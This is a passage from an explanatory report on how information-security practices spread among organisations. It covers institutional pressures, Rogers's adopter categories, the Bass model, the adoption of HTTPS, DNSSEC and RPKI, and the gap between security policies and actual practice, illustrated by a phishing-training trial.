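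Those estimates leave out effects that work through a company's own assessment of its needs. Including them raises the estimated effect of normative pressure to about 0.37 and that of coercive pressure to about 0.30, so which of the top two ranks first depends on whether these indirect effects are counted. The pressures may also affect different things. In a further analysis, coercive pressure was linked mainly to security technology and qualified staff, and normative pressure to ordinary employees' awareness of security.

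In Cavusoglu and colleagues' survey, as in Kam and colleagues', the same person rated both the pressure and the company's security, which can exaggerate the link between them. Before any adjustment for the other pressures, the correlations between mimetic pressure and the three kinds of security resources were between 0.49 and 0.57, at least five times the average that Heugens and Lander found for mimetic pressure. Much of that difference is more likely to come from having one person answer both sets of questions than from companies watching their competitors unusually closely on security. Cavusoglu and colleagues ran two statistical checks for this single-respondent bias and judged it unlikely to be serious, but they acknowledged that managers who cared a lot about security may have been keener to take part, which could also have inflated the links.

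The survey measured only perceived pressure. A company that has just hired a security officer may notice rules that had applied to it for years, in which case the investment causes the perceived pressure. The researchers accounted for the company's size, its IT skills and whether it was in finance, but not for how often attackers targeted it. Companies under frequent attack might both spend more on security and pay more attention to what competitors and regulators are doing.

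Researchers also use the same label for different things. In *Investigating the Impact of Institutional Pressures on Information Security Compliance in Organizations*, AlKalbani and colleagues measured mimetic pressure by the perceived benefits of security, reasoning that organizations copy one another when they hear about these benefits. But an organization that complies because it expects fewer incidents may not be copying anyone, and if it is, the reason may not be uncertainty about what works. The positive result from Oman is therefore weak evidence that mimetic pressure affects security.

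Jeyaraj and Zadeh used the 10-K reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than questionnaires. They analysed the reports with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. They then tested how far the pressures they found explained companies' responses to cyber threats. Because the reports are annual, the researchers could look at effects over time, which isn't possible with a single survey.

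A 10-K report contains what a company tells investors about security, and lawyers have good reasons to borrow wording that has caused no trouble for a competitor. A company could copy a paragraph about network monitoring without changing how it monitors its network. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission also issued guidance in 2011 on disclosing cyber risks, which could make filings more alike even if no company read another's. Persistent mimetic effects in these reports are plausible evidence that companies copy each other's language, but they are much weaker evidence of copied defences.

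Location may matter too. Heugens and Lander found that correlations between pressure and similarity were about 0.09 lower in American studies than in others, after controlling for sector and whether the organizations were private. Surveys of American companies and Omani public bodies might therefore produce different results even with identical questions.

Together, the surveys provide slight evidence that coercive pressure has the most influence, and the history of the payment card standard and breach notification laws also supports this. The evidence for ranking normative pressure above mimetic pressure is much weaker, because the measures of those two overlap most.

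### A design that could separate the pressures

A better study would need a practice that outsiders can observe, and changes in each pressure that don't depend on how secure a company already is. One suitable practice is publishing security.txt, a file at a standard location on a company's website that gives an address for reporting security flaws. A program could check thousands of websites for the file every week, so researchers wouldn't need to ask managers about it.

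Researchers could measure coercive pressure by studying a law with a size threshold, such as one that requires the file from companies with at least 50 employees. Companies with 48 and 52 employees probably have similar competitors, staff and attackers. If they were equally likely to have the file before the law, but many more of the larger ones have it afterwards, the law is the best explanation. The comparison would still understate the law's effect if the smaller companies copied the larger ones, or if some companies stayed at 49 employees to avoid the rule.

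Researchers could test the other two pressures in an experiment on companies the law does not cover. They would write to all of them explaining the file, and choose at random which letters also include the number of competitors that publish one, and which include a professional body's recommendation. Some companies would get both additions and some neither. Random choice makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including the threats they face, so researchers would not have to measure those threats. Experiments like this are feasible. In 2016, Frank Li and colleagues varied the recipients and content of warnings about insecure systems to see which warnings got operators to act.

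If 20% of companies adopt the file after the plain letter, reliably detecting a rise to 25% would take about 2,200 companies, roughly 1,100 whose letter includes a given addition and 1,100 whose letter doesn't. Each company can count towards both comparisons, so the experiment would need no more than this, but that is still more than seven times the size of the largest survey in the table.

The letters would not separate blind copying from learning, because a company told that most of its competitors publish the file may conclude that the file is useful. Another version of the letter could add that companies with the file had received few useful reports. If companies still followed their competitors after reading that, learning would be a poor explanation.

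One line about a professional body is also a weak substitute for years of training and conferences. To study the effects of that experience, researchers could follow security officers who move from companies that have the file to companies that don't. A company may hire such an officer because it already plans to change its practices, so the fairest comparisons would come from unplanned vacancies, such as those after a sudden illness, though there would be far fewer of them. The file also costs almost nothing to publish, and a company that adds it after reading a letter might ignore the same letter about an annual penetration test.

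## The S-curve and the speed of adoption

Researchers who checked thousands of websites for a security.txt file every week could plot the share that publish one over time. For many practices that became common, this plot is an *S-curve*, in which cumulative adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa followed this pattern. Researchers use diffusion theory to try to predict whether companies will take two years or twenty to converge on a practice, which the three institutional pressures don't predict.

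### Early and late adopters

Rogers sorted adopters by how early they take up an innovation. He assumed that adoption dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and divided it at whole standard deviations from the average date:

| Category | Share of adopters | When they adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two before |
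| Early majority | 34% | Up to one before |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one after |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after |

Suppose companies in an industry began requiring multi-factor authentication in mid-2020 on average, with a standard deviation of two years. A company that started in early 2017 would be an early adopter, and one that started in 2023 would be a laggard.

The share of companies in each adopter category follows from how the categories are defined, so finding that 16% of a field are laggards isn't a discovery. Researchers can't assign companies to categories until adoption is over, and the categories exclude companies that never adopt. Early and late adopters may also have different motives, which can't be determined from adoption dates alone.

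The names of the adopter categories also imply a judgement. A company that did not yet require regular password changes in 2010 looked like a laggard, but by 2017 its policy matched NIST's guidance.

### Why preventive practices spread slowly

Rogers thought that five attributes of an innovation, as potential adopters perceive them, affect how fast it spreads. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, went through all five for tetracycline, an antibiotic that American doctors took up very quickly after its launch in November 1953. An annual penetration test does worse on most of them:

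| Attribute | Tetracycline | Annual penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Fewer side effects than three rival drugs, at the same price | Hard to judge, because nobody sees the breaches it prevents |
| Compatibility with existing values | Doctors were already enthusiastic about antibiotics | Some engineers dislike having outsiders attack their systems |
| Complexity | Chemically similar to two drugs already in use | The company must choose what to test and then fix what the testers find |
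| Trialability | A doctor could try it on one patient | A company can test one system first |
| Observability | The doctor soon saw whether the patient recovered | The report is easy to see, but the added security isn't |

There is a little evidence on how these attributes work in security. *ISO 27001 Adoption* (Chung, 2010) surveyed 52 organizations in Taiwan about ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It covered relative advantage, compatibility, complexity and the three institutional pressures. Complexity and institutional pressure strongly affected whether organizations intended to adopt the standard. But such a small survey could easily have missed an effect of the other attributes, and organizations don't always do what they intend.

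Most security practices are what Rogers called preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid something unwanted later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that such innovations spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. He was writing about preventing addiction, but the delay can be even longer for security practices. A control that halves a company's 5% yearly chance of a breach prevents one breach every forty years on average.

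A customer's or insurer's demand can speed up adoption of a practice whose benefits would otherwise be distant. Meeting the demand brings an immediate benefit, such as a contract, which adds to what Rogers calls the practice's relative advantage.

### The Bass model

In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), the American marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation that produces an S-curve from two influences. He tested it on eleven household products and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. The same equation works for companies adopting a practice.

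Let *m* be the number of companies that will ever adopt, which is the ceiling, and *N* the number that have adopted so far. A company that hasn't yet adopted can do so in the coming year for two reasons:

1. Something outside the group of adopters, such as a law or an advertisement, persuades it. The chance of this is *p*, however many others have adopted.
2. Earlier adopters influence it. The chance of this grows with the share that have adopted, *N/m*, and *q* is the strength of the influence.

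Its total chance is therefore *p + qN/m*. Since *m − N* companies have yet to adopt, the expected number of new adopters is

*new adopters = (p + qN/m)(m − N)*

At first *N* is small, so there are few adopters to imitate. Near the end *m − N* is small, so few companies are left to persuade. New adoption peaks in between, which gives the S its steep middle.

If *q* is zero, the same fraction of the remaining companies adopts each year, so the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens, instead of forming an S. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves* uses this difference in shape to distinguish spread within a group from an outside push, and illustrates the method with bribery in pop radio.

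For 100 companies with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.4, the equation gives 0.03 × 100 = 3 new adopters in the first year, when nobody has adopted yet. In the second year, it gives (0.03 + 0.4 × 3/100) × 97, or about 4.1. The table continues the calculation for ten years. Its last two columns show the effect of a mandate with a deadline in year 4, which raises *p* to 0.3 for that year only.

| Year | New adopters | Total | New adopters with mandate | Total with mandate |
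|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 28.2 | 11.5 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 38.4 | 11.3 | 65.9 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 49.7 | 10.0 | 75.9 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 61.2 | 8.0 | 84.0 |
| 9 | 10.7 | 71.9 | 5.9 | 89.8 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 80.8 | 4.0 | 93.8 |

Without the mandate, new adoption peaks in year 8. In Bass's original version, time is continuous and the peak comes at ln(*q/p*)/(*p + q*), almost exactly year 6. The yearly version peaks later because a company that adopts in January influences nobody until the following year.

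These values are fairly typical, though *p* is high. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes, gives average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for *p* and between 0.38 and 0.53 for *q*. How quickly adoption starts depends heavily on *p*. If *p* were 0.001 instead of 0.03, new adoptions in the continuous version of the model would peak after 15 years.

The mandate adds about 24 companies in year 4. The gap between the totals with and without the mandate grows to about 27 by year 6, because the extra adopters influence others, and then shrinks as both totals approach the ceiling. With the mandate, the total passes half the field in year 5 instead of year 8. The same mandate in year 8 would add only 14 companies at once, because fewer would be left to adopt.

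A similar jump happened in Taiwan, where the government set a 2009 deadline for its most important agencies to be certified under ISO 27001. Chung reports that more than a hundred organizations obtained certificates that year. The international register listed 373 Taiwanese certificates in May 2010, so over a quarter of them may have been issued in 2009.

The calculation probably overstates one effect of a mandate and omits another. It treats a company that complied reluctantly as just as persuasive as one that chose the practice, which seems doubtful. It also keeps the ceiling at 100, although many mandates are mainly meant to reach companies that would never have adopted the practice otherwise.

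The two parameters don't correspond neatly to the three pressures. A law would normally count towards *p* and copying towards *q*. But if every adopter demands the practice from its suppliers, adoption also speeds up as *N* grows, so *q* will include that coercive pressure.

### Encrypted websites

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops others on the network from reading or changing a page in transit, and a certificate lets the browser check that it has reached the right site.

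HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s and spread slowly for twenty years. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, counted fewer than 300,000 certificates when .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and encryption used a lot of computing power. Visa and MasterCard required online merchants to use encryption, but most other sites didn't adopt it.

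Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has measured the share of pages that its users load over HTTPS. The worldwide figures are approximate:

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS | What changed around then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 39% | Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, opened its free certificate service to the public in December 2015 |
| End of 2016 | 46% | In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords |
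| End of 2017 | 67% | In October 2017 Chrome extended its warning to any unencrypted page where a user types something |
| End of 2018 | 77% | Since July 2018 Chrome had labelled all unencrypted pages "Not secure" |
| February 2020 | 81% | Let's Encrypt issued its billionth certificate |

The Firefox figure has stayed near 80% since. Google's figures for Chrome are higher. In October 2025 the company reported that HTTPS had risen from 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the operating system, and had then levelled off. It also announced a plan for Chrome to ask users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026.

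HTTPS adoption followed an S-curve, but the Bass model with fixed *p* and *q* can't produce this one. Dividing the equation by *N* gives the number of new adopters per existing adopter, (*p/N + q/m*)(*m − N*), which falls as *N* grows, whatever the ceiling *m*. In the worked example, it drops from 136% in year 2 to 77% in year 3. For HTTPS, it rose from about 18% in 2016 to about 46% in 2017, measured against the share at the start of each year. The HTTPS figures vary by a few points from week to week, but not by enough to explain this increase.

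So something in 2017 sped up adoption more than imitation alone would. The browser warnings are an obvious candidate, but free certificates may also have contributed. They had had a year to reach hosting companies, and Bass and two colleagues later extended the model so that a lower price speeds up both kinds of influence. Both changes affected the whole web at roughly the same time, which leaves no unaffected sites for comparison and makes their effects hard to separate.

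The series also counts page loads rather than decisions to adopt HTTPS. In April 2016, the company behind WordPress.com turned on HTTPS for more than a million customers' websites, using certificates from Let's Encrypt. The owners of those sites didn't have to imitate anyone or even know about the change.

### Protocols that need other adopters

HTTPS protects a website's visitors even if other sites don't use it, but some security protocols bring adopters little benefit until many others adopt them too. Ozment and Schechter call the result a bootstrapping problem, in which nobody adopts a protocol even though everybody would gain if enough of them did.

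They write the benefit to each adopter, when a share *x* of users has adopted, as

*B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = eᴹ − 1*

Here *M* is the benefit to each user once everybody has adopted, and the logarithm means that each further adopter adds a little less than the one before. A user adopts when *B(x)* exceeds the cost *c*. The tipping point, at which the benefit just covers the cost, is therefore

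*x = (eᶜ − 1)/(eᴹ − 1)*

If *M* is 3 and *c* is 1, the tipping point is 9%. Below that share, no company wants to adopt before the others, even though universal adoption would be worth three times what it costs. Doubling the cost to 2 raises the tipping point to about 33%, and halving it to 0.5 lowers the tipping point to 3.4%.

Protocols that prove who sent a message have an additional problem while only some senders use them. Suppose your bank starts signing its emails digitally, and you get an unsigned one in its name but don't know whether the bank signs everything. If you accept the message, a forger only has to leave out the signature to fool you. If you reject all unsigned mail, you lose touch with everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

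Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get a protocol past the tipping point. A mandate can penalize everyone who refuses to adopt it, or just enough users to start the process. A subsidy can lower the cost of adoption, and a group can agree to adopt together. Designers can also bundle the protocol with something users already want. In hindsight, Let's Encrypt was a subsidy, and the browser warnings worked much like a mandate. Browser makers also used bundling by supporting HTTP/2, a faster version of the web protocol, only on encrypted sites.

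Some protocols avoid the problem because one organization can get nearly all of the benefit by adopting them alone. SSH, for example, replaced its insecure predecessors without a mandate. Administrators use it to control servers remotely over an encrypted connection, and those servers mostly belong to their own employer. The program keeps a record of which servers have proved their identity before and uses it to determine which ones should do so again.

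Getting DNSSEC adopted has been much harder. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. A signature protects a visitor only if the visitor's software or network checks it, and checking does nothing for unsigned names. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would help other protocols spread. A signed domain can announce which protocols it uses, so someone who receives an email from a bank could tell whether it should carry a signature.

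Registries, which keep the lists of names under endings such as .com, had to adopt DNSSEC early but had little reason to. Ozment and Schechter quote Olaf Kolkman, who helped run the standards work, as seeing "no obvious immediate benefits" for them. He had also found that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed. Operators signed the DNS root in 2010 and .com in 2011. By then HTTPS had removed part of DNSSEC's advantage, because visitors usually get a certificate warning when a forged DNS answer sends them to the wrong server. Today only about one .com name in twenty is signed.

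The Netherlands did much better, with well over half of .nl names signed. The Dutch registry gave the companies that sell its names a discount on signed ones. Ozment and Schechter had expected that charging more for secured names would send customers to cheaper, insecure ones. The Dutch result fits that reasoning, since signed names were discounted and widely adopted.

Secure routing also started slowly, but then spread further. The networks that make up the internet announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and for a long time they accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally diverted much of the site's worldwide traffic to itself. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which became widely available in 2011, lets the holder of a block of addresses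 sign a statement about which network may announce that block. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement.

By early 2019, signed statements covered well under a fifth of the routes in IPv4, the older and still larger address system. The share passed half in May 2024. Between those dates, AT&T began rejecting route announcements that contradicted the signed statements, and other large carriers followed over the next few years. Because so much traffic crosses these carriers, signing gave small networks real protection even though most networks still didn't check announcements.

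The formula for *B(x)* depends only on how many users have adopted, not on which ones. Ozment and Schechter present it as a simplification of a more general model in which the identity of the adopters matters. For routing, adoption by a dozen carriers may matter more than adoption by thousands of small networks.

RPKI also avoids the problem of the unsigned email, because a network that checks routes can still accept those for which no statement exists, so it doesn't cut off anyone who hasn't adopted RPKI. RPKI checks only which network a route starts from. BGPsec, a later protocol, would verify the whole path, but hardly anyone uses it because it works only if every network along the path takes part.

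### Other causes of an S-curve

An S-curve is weak evidence that companies influenced one another, because companies that ignore each other can produce one too. Suppose a security product costs $1,000 and gets $100 cheaper every year. Each company buys it once the price falls to the most it would pay, regardless of what other companies do. If these maximum prices follow a bell curve with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $100, about 2% of companies will have bought the product after three years, when it costs $700. The share then rises to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% over the next four years. The shares from 2% to 84% almost exactly match the cutoffs between Rogers's adopter categories.

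*Innovation diffusion in time and space* (Kandler and Steele, 2009) compares models based on social learning with models based on differences between adopters, and finds that both fit the typical S-curve. It concludes that researchers need other information about the setting to tell how much each factor contributes.

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more hopeful. Young distinguishes three kinds of influence:

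- **Contagion.** People adopt after contact with someone who has adopted.
- **Social influence.** People adopt once enough others have.
- **Social learning.** People adopt once they have seen enough evidence that the innovation works.

Each explanation implies a characteristic pattern in the adoption curve, even when adopters differ, so a detailed curve can rule some explanations out. For example, HTTPS adoption did not fit the Bass model with fixed parameters. This excluded that model but did not show which of the remaining explanations was right.

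The best-known warning against inferring influence from adoption dates comes from a study of tetracycline. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed the drug's spread among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. They asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion, and took adoption dates from prescription records. Their 1966 book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard demonstration that a new practice spreads from colleague to colleague. Burt (1987) reanalysed the data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* and doubted that contagion was the main force.

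Van den Bulte and Lilien looked at how the drug companies had marketed the drug at the time. Lederle, which launched the first brand, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also bought 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to doctors everywhere. When the original researchers asked doctors what first influenced them, 57% credited the sales representatives and 7% their colleagues. When asked what influenced them most, 38% credited the representatives and 20% their colleagues.

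Van den Bulte and Lilien's statistical test used 121 of the doctors, 105 of whom had adopted the drug within 17 months. They measured in four ways how exposed each doctor was to colleagues who already prescribed it. When the model left out advertising, all four measures had a positive effect on adoption, although one effect was only weakly significant, and doctors with the most exposure had two to three times the odds of adopting. They then added the number of pages that drug companies had bought in three medical magazines. None of the four exposure effects remained significant, but Lederle's advertising had an effect in every version of the model.

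Colleagues may still have had an influence. The advertising figures were the same for every doctor in a given month, so their apparent effect could be due to anything else that changed over those months. They were also correlated with exposure to colleagues, at 0.68 to 0.80 for Lederle, which makes the two effects hard to separate among 121 people. Other researchers have since found an effect of doctors' networks in the same data, but the original evidence for contagion is much weaker than it seemed for decades. Advertising and contagion are hard to separate in security too, because vendors advertise a product most heavily in the years when companies are watching one another buy it.

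### Ceilings, failures and companies that quit

Forecasting adoption also requires knowing the ceiling, and early figures contain little information about it. In the worked example, 19.5 of the 100 companies have adopted after four years. With a ceiling of 200, *p* = 0.015 and *q* = 0.38, there would be 19.9 adopters by then. No real data could distinguish the two cases at that point, although the second practice will eventually spread to twice as many companies.

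Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, note that fitting all three parameters takes at least four observations. They advise instead setting the ceiling from outside evidence, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. They add that a company launching a product has already made its main investment decisions by the time it has enough data for a good estimate. A regulator who waits to see whether a practice will spread by itself has much the same problem.

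The choice of ceiling can also change what a finished curve seems to show. If every page could eventually use HTTPS, the share of remaining unencrypted page loads that switched fell from 39% in 2017 to 30% in 2018, which would suggest that an outside push was fading. If the ceiling for Firefox users was 82%, the share of page loads that switched, out of those that still could, rose from 58% to 67%, as expected when imitation is getting stronger.

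Most of what researchers know about diffusion comes from innovations that succeeded. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on such cases will make almost any new product look promising. Security also has many failures to study, including public key pinning, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2015. Pinning let a website tell browsers to accept only certain encryption keys, but a site that lost its keys could lock out its own visitors. Few sites used it, and Google removed it from Chrome within about four years. Anyone who estimates *p* and *q* from HTTPS and SSH alone will be too optimistic about the next protocol.

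The basic Bass model also counts only first adoptions, so it does not account for *discontinuance*, which is dropping a practice after adopting it. If 10% of the adopters in the worked example quit each year and can be persuaded again later, the number of companies using the practice levels off at about 77, while the number that have ever adopted it still approaches 100.

Rogers distinguished dropping an innovation for a better one from dropping it out of disappointment. Companies have dropped forced password changes for both reasons, some replacing them with longer passwords and others deciding they weren't worth the annoyance. A company can also stop using a practice without deciding to, as when card-security controls lapse between assessments, and still be counted as an adopter. To detect these changes, researchers have to keep checking the same companies after they adopt, which takes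 more work than recording a single adoption date.

### Fields with fewer than twenty firms

All of these problems get worse when there are few possible adopters, as with the companies that develop the most capable AI models, browser makers, and card brands.

In a field of twelve firms, each adoption moves the curve by more than eight percentage points, and Rogers's innovator category would amount to about a third of one firm. Chance also has a large effect on when adoption starts. If each firm has a 3% chance per year of adopting when no other firm has, there is a 69% chance that none adopts in the first year and a 48% chance that none does in the first two. A researcher might mistake two years without adopters for resistance. Among a thousand companies with the same 3% chance, a year without an adopter is practically impossible.

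Firms in a small field can also agree to act together. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced on the same day that their browsers would drop two outdated versions of the encryption used in HTTPS. A plot of those four decisions is a vertical line, which no values of *p* and *q* can explain because the equation describes companies that decide separately.

A researcher studying a small field can count every firm, which avoids sampling error. The researcher can also use adoption dates to test whether firms acted independently. Suppose seven of twelve firms adopt a practice in the quarter after an international summit. If each firm had independently picked one of twelve quarters at random, the chance of seven or more picking that quarter would be about one in 66,000. The firms almost certainly responded to something in common or to each other, provided that the researcher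 chose the quarter because of the summit and not because of the cluster. The dates alone can't show whether the firms responded to the summit, responded to a scare the month before, or followed the first firm to adopt.

The order of events can still eliminate some explanations. If nine of the twelve firms adopted the practice before a law requiring it passed, the law can't explain why they did, unless they expected it. Nine firms are few enough that a researcher can read what each of them wrote at the time and interview the people who made the decision.

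## Adoption on paper and adoption in practice

Researchers who plot how a security practice spreads usually count a company as an adopter once it has a policy, a certificate or a product, because outsiders can observe those. A hospital that wrote a backup policy in 2015 and forgot about it therefore looks the same on an adoption curve as one that has tested its backups every month since.

*Decoupling* is a gap between a formally adopted policy and what people do, or between what they do and the intended result. *Symbolic adoption* means taking up a practice for show, and *substantive adoption* means building it into daily work. Many companies fall in between, for example by requiring multi-factor authentication for office staff but not for the engineers who run the servers.

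### Why organizations keep structure and work apart

Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that decoupling is a normal way for organizations to cope with outside expectations. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organization gains legitimacy, and with it money and other support, by having the offices, policies and programmes that outsiders think proper, whether or not these make it work better.
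2. Those visible structures can conflict with the work.
3. Close checks on whether the work matches the structure would put the conflict on record and cost the organization legitimacy.
4. The organization therefore keeps the structure for outsiders, lets staff work as circumstances require, and avoids checking closely whether the two match.

One of their examples for the first premise is the "No Smoking" sign, which an organization needs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Another is economic forecasting. If a plan fails, managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were prudent, even if nobody read it. A company that has suffered a breach can point to its written risk assessment for the same purpose.

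The second premise holds partly because general rules do not suit every work situation. A hospital may require each nurse to log in separately and log out before leaving a computer. In an emergency ward, this takes time at every bedside, so staff may leave one computer logged in for everybody. Outsiders can also make incompatible demands. For example, an auditor may want a company to keep detailed records of its users' activity, while a privacy regulator wants it to delete them.

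Meyer and Rowan considered other ways to resolve the conflict. The hospital could refuse the rule, cut itself off from the people who expect it, admit that the rule doesn't fit the work, or promise to reform. Each would lose the hospital support or make its present arrangements look improper. But the hospital could also buy a system that lets nurses log in by tapping a badge, which would remove much of the conflict. The second premise therefore depends on technology and money, and can stop being true.

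The third premise is weaker where outsiders inspect the work themselves. Meyer and Rowan thought that accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies mostly accept an organization's credentials at face value, especially where results are hard to evaluate, as in schools. The results of security work are also hard to evaluate.

If the argument is right, organizations in one industry will have similar formal structures but vary a good deal in practice, and a researcher who counts policies will overestimate how alike they are. The researcher Fredrik Björck applied this idea to security. According to Hou, Gao and Heeks, in *The Influence of Institutional Forces on Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*, he suggested that isomorphism can explain why security policies become "paper tigers", but gave no evidence.

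Companies can decouple policy from practice without acting in bad faith. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) found, from 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies, that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unintended. An investigator who finds an unused backup policy therefore can't tell from that alone whether managers wrote it to deceive a customer or each office assumed that another was making the backups.

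### Policies nobody follows and practices that don't work

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, people don't do what the policy requires. International Control Services, the manufacturer that told its insurer it used multi-factor authentication, is an example if the insurer's account was correct. Payment card controls that lapse between assessments are another, and so are safety commitments that AI developers have not kept. In *means–ends decoupling*, people carry out the practice but it does little to achieve its purpose. Forced password changes come close to this, since companies enforced them strictly for years for little benefit.

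Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and more consequential kind. Outsiders increasingly want organizations to show that they follow their policies, which makes an empty policy riskier. But organizations can meet that demand by carrying out practices whose effects nobody can judge.

An inspector can expose a policy that nobody follows by asking to see, for example, last month's backup. But when everybody follows a practice that doesn't work, only evidence about results, such as the 2010 study of password changes, can expose the problem. An inspector may help to keep that practice going by failing any company that drops it.

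Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to have three effects, all of which are easy to imagine in security:

- **More complex organizations.** A company sets up a team to answer customers' security questionnaires.
- **Constant reform.** It rewrites its policies after each audit, because it can't tell whether the last version worked.
- **Diverted resources.** Engineers collect screenshots for auditors instead of fixing flaws.

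Evidence from charities suggests that a practice can vary widely among the organizations that adopt it. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, which the sector had borrowed from business. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, but the documents they called strategic plans differed greatly. Some organizations struggled to put the plan into practice, while others made planning a routine that had little connection with their main goals.

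The wider definition of decoupling risks weakening the concept's connection to institutional theory. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) raise this concern in the title of a commentary, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* One reason for concern is that practices often fail simply because people were wrong about them, and institutional theory isn't needed to explain those failures. It is useful for explaining cases where a company keeps a practice for the sake of legitimacy despite good evidence that the practice does little.

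### A trial of phishing training

Phishing training could be a case of means–ends decoupling, because companies do carry it out. Many send their staff fake phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. US health regulations require hospitals to train their workforce in security, and insurers often ask about training.

Grant Ho and colleagues tested such lessons at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, and published the results in 2025 as *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of several kinds of lesson or to a control group that got none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

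The content of the message mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients fell for a request to update their Outlook password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least one phishing link.

An attacker needs only one person to click. Suppose one writes to 20 employees, each with a 10% chance of falling for the message. The chance that at least one employee falls for it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the attacker still succeeds about 82% of the time.

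Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their mandatory annual security course and whether they failed a simulation. The researchers did not choose when people took the course, so this part of the study was not an experiment. They also could not compare the staff with people who had never taken one.

The effect may be small because hardly anyone studied the lessons. In about three-quarters of cases people spent a minute or less on the training page, and about a third closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital system carried out its training policy, but many employees did not really take the training, so the example doesn't fit neatly into either kind of decoupling.

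The trial covered one employer, and a better course might do more. Training could also make people quicker to report a suspicious message, which a count of clicks would miss. But a hospital that found the results convincing would still have to train its staff, because the law requires training whether or not it works.

### Do late adopters only want to look good?

DiMaggio and Powell argue that early adopters want results, while later ones want legitimacy. This implies that late adopters are more likely to adopt for show.

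The usual evidence is Tolbert and Zucker's 1983 study of civil-service reform, under which cities hired officials on merit, for example by examination, instead of giving jobs to political supporters. The reform spread quickly in states that required their cities to adopt it. In states that left the choice to the cities, it spread gradually, and adoption became less closely linked to a city's own characteristics over time.

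Tolbert and Zucker recorded when each city adopted the reform, but not what its officials wanted or whether the city then hired on merit. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, by Angst, Block and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that younger cities adopted the reform more substantively. It argues that a reform is by definition a change meant to improve something. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a city could pass civil-service rules and go on rewarding its supporters.

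Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, came closer to observing what adopters did. They studied total quality management, a programme in which staff measure their work and look for ways to improve it, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. They used a survey of which elements each hospital used to compare its programme with the standard version, and measured efficiency and legitimacy from other records. Early adopters tended to adapt the programme to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy.

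This is better evidence for the thesis, but it has other possible explanations. The hospitals with the most to gain may have adopted first, in which case later ones would have gained less efficiency whatever their motives. A late adopter may also choose the standard version because consultants sell it ready-made.

Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss challenged the thesis in their 2009 paper *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, which also used data on quality management in American hospitals. They argued that the wish to perform better and the wish to look better usually go together. In their view, the main change over time is that early adopters see an opportunity to gain in both ways, while later adopters want to avoid losing in both.

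The disagreement is over whether one motive displaces the other. In security, the two seem easy to combine. The first bank in a region to give its staff security keys may hope for both fewer break-ins and good publicity, and the last may fear both a break-in and an embarrassing audit. As with password expiry, managers' stated reasons can't resolve the disagreement.

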